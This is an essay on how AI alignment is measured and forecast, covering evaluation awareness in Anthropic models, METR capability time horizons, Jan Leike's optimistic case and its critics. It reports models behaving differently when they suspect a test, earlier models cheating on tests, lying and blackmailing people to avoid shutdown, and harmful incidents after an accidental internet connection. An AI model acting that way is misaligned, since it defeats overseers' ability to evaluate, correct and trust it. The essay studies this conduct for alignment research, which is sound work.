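The incidents provide some evidence that earlier alignment tests gave warning. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames its own operational security and two faults in the models that it had described in reports on earlier models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The tests therefore identified the right kind of failure in advance, but they did not lead anyone to predict when it would happen or how serious it would be.

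### Models that suspect a test

The biggest problem with using misbehaviour rates as an indicator is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The model may not have believed this, or acted on it, in all of those cases.

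cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic's own report on the model. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examined the model's internal signals in each transcript of an automated audit, and an AI judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a definite choice the model made.

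| Model | Audit transcripts where awareness of a test shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

How much this matters depends on a number that Anthropic has not given. Let s be the share of cases in which awareness affects the model, a the rate of misbehaviour in those cases, and b the rate in the rest. Then

measured rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

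In ordinary use the model seldom suspects a test, so the rate that matters is close to b, its rate of misbehaviour when awareness does not affect it. If the measured rate is 3.1 per cent and Mythos 5.2 never misbehaves when awareness affects it, b depends on s, the share of test cases that awareness affects. It is 5.4 per cent if s is 0.43 and 78 per cent if s is 0.96. These figures combine results from different tests and assume the worst about the model, so they are not estimates of its behaviour. They show that a low measured rate can guarantee little when s is large.

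The test could also overstate the danger, because a model that thinks a situation is unreal may do things it would otherwise avoid. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected it to the real internet. In such cases a exceeds b. In the essay, cheema objects that Anthropic estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect.

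Researchers measured how awareness of tests affects Sonnet 4.5's behaviour by suppressing part of that awareness. Publishing every model's rate of misaligned behaviour with and without this suppression would give a far better indicator than either rate alone. A shrinking gap between the two would be evidence that models behave the same whether or not they suspect a test, and it would be hard to fake without making their behaviour more consistent.

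The tools for measuring alignment may get worse. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, charities and universities about how people's ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems is likely to change. The paper's subtitle indicates that all three may become harder. Forecasting alignment therefore requires forecasting how well people will be able to measure it.

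### Why capability is easier to track

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes a capability indicator that comes close to meeting all the requirements. The indicator is a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025, METR put the time horizon of the best models at about an hour. In its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, it put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

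This measure is useful because hours of human work mean the same thing when testers replace the tasks, so the series can continue after the old tasks become too easy. Anyone can also turn it into a dated forecast. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would go from 27 hours to a working month of about 170 hours in under ten months, or by the autumn of 2027.

Such forecasts can still miss by a wide margin. In March 2025 METR estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. At that pace, a one-hour horizon would have grown to about 7 hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of the actual figure. The comparison is inexact because the tasks changed.

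The measure is also running short of tasks that are hard enough. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR (2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up from the previous version on tasks with checkable answers, but relied mainly on one task and on information from Anthropic.

Alignment has no comparable unit, partly because a single success is weaker evidence of alignment than of capability. A model that completes a 27-hour task has shown that it can, but one that behaves well for 27 hours has shown only that it did so on that occasion, perhaps because it suspected a test. The closest equivalent is probably the expert time needed to make a model misbehave, which is also measured in human hours and which testers can keep measuring as attacks change. Nobody has yet shown that it predicts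 anything.

### The case that alignment looks solvable

Jan Leike, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, made the best-known optimistic case in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He says that in early 2025 he was nervous enough to write an internal memo. Models trained with heavy reinforcement learning were cheating on tests and lying, and many would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. By the end of that year, he thought the evidence showed that developers could manage such problems.

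Leike's main indicator is automated auditing. One AI model tries to make another misbehave by putting it in a tempting scenario, such as one where it could prevent its own imminent shutdown by harming people, and a third model judges the result. On this measure, Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released in May. Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with it. He calls the measure very imperfect but the best available.

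Leike was most encouraged that some example data, some training prompts and a modified reward were enough to bring one family of failures, which includes blackmail, down to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Anthropic also removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, and the model became less suspicious and less misaligned. Leike takes this as a sign that awareness of testing explains only a small part of the gains. The figures for Mythos 5.2 now give less support to that reading, which was reasonable for the 2025 models.

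Leike expects many current alignment methods to stop working when people can no longer read and understand what models produce, as they still can today. He plans to build a model that people can trust and that does alignment research as well as they do, then have it work on this harder problem. By his account, Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code.

He names a few areas where researchers can measure progress. For supervising models stronger than their supervisors, the usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

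PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak supervisor's score, S is the score of a strong model trained on the weak supervisor's labels, and C is the score of the same strong model trained on correct labels. If W is 60, S is 75 and C is 90, the PGR is 0.5. Unlike most other indicators, PGR has a known ceiling of 1. But nobody can calculate C without correct labels, and Leike worries most about tasks where people can't supply them. His team made little progress in 2025 on these "fuzzy" tasks, which need judgement and have no clear right answer, despite considerable effort.

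In the most specific objection, a reader commenting on the essay argues that human science corrects its errors because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If one model or a few closely related ones did most alignment research, they would make the same mistakes, and no independent group would catch them. Small judgements run through all of the work, from how to write a program to which result looks interesting, so people could not isolate and check them. The commenter expects these errors to become more common as models move beyond what people can evaluate.

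The replications that Leike proposes as a safeguard would help with random errors but much less with shared ones.

Other critics accept much of his evidence but dispute what it implies. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, begins by granting that most current language models are pretty well aligned. The disagreement is over whether good behaviour in models that people can supervise is evidence about models that they can't. Optimists can point out that today's models are not the ruthless optimisers that some early theorists expected. Pessimists can answer that the conditions they fear have not arrived yet, so we would expect good behaviour so far on either view.

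To help resolve this disagreement, an indicator would have to come from small-scale tests that reproduce the hard conditions. For example, researchers could have weaker models or non-experts supervise a strong model on work that experts can check afterwards, and measure whether undetected errors become rarer with each model generation. This would test supervision before it becomes indispensable, but it works only while some experts can still check the answers.

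### Forecasts with dates

Few people have put a date on solving alignment. OpenAI set the best-known deadline in July 2023, when it created a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The deadline was a goal, not a prediction, and the team broke up in May 2024. Leike's 2026 essay gives no date. In April 2025, Amodei expressed hope for an "MRI for AI" between 2030 and 2035, but this concerns only interpretability.

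Other forecasts estimate the risk from misalignment rather than when alignment will be solved. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 per cent, given the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. He thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it. If he is right, the date when alignment is solved depends on decisions that companies and governments have not yet made, so trends in past scores cannot predict it.

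Forecasters can more easily predict when a narrow question will be settled. They could ask whether, by the end of 2028, outside testers will have found unauthorised use of external resources in fewer than one in 10,000 scenarios for each of three successive leading models. The testers would have to build the scenarios after each model finished training and report the rate again with the model's awareness of testing suppressed. By the formula for trials with no failures, each model would need to pass at least 30,000 scenarios, about 18 times as many as Siren has now.
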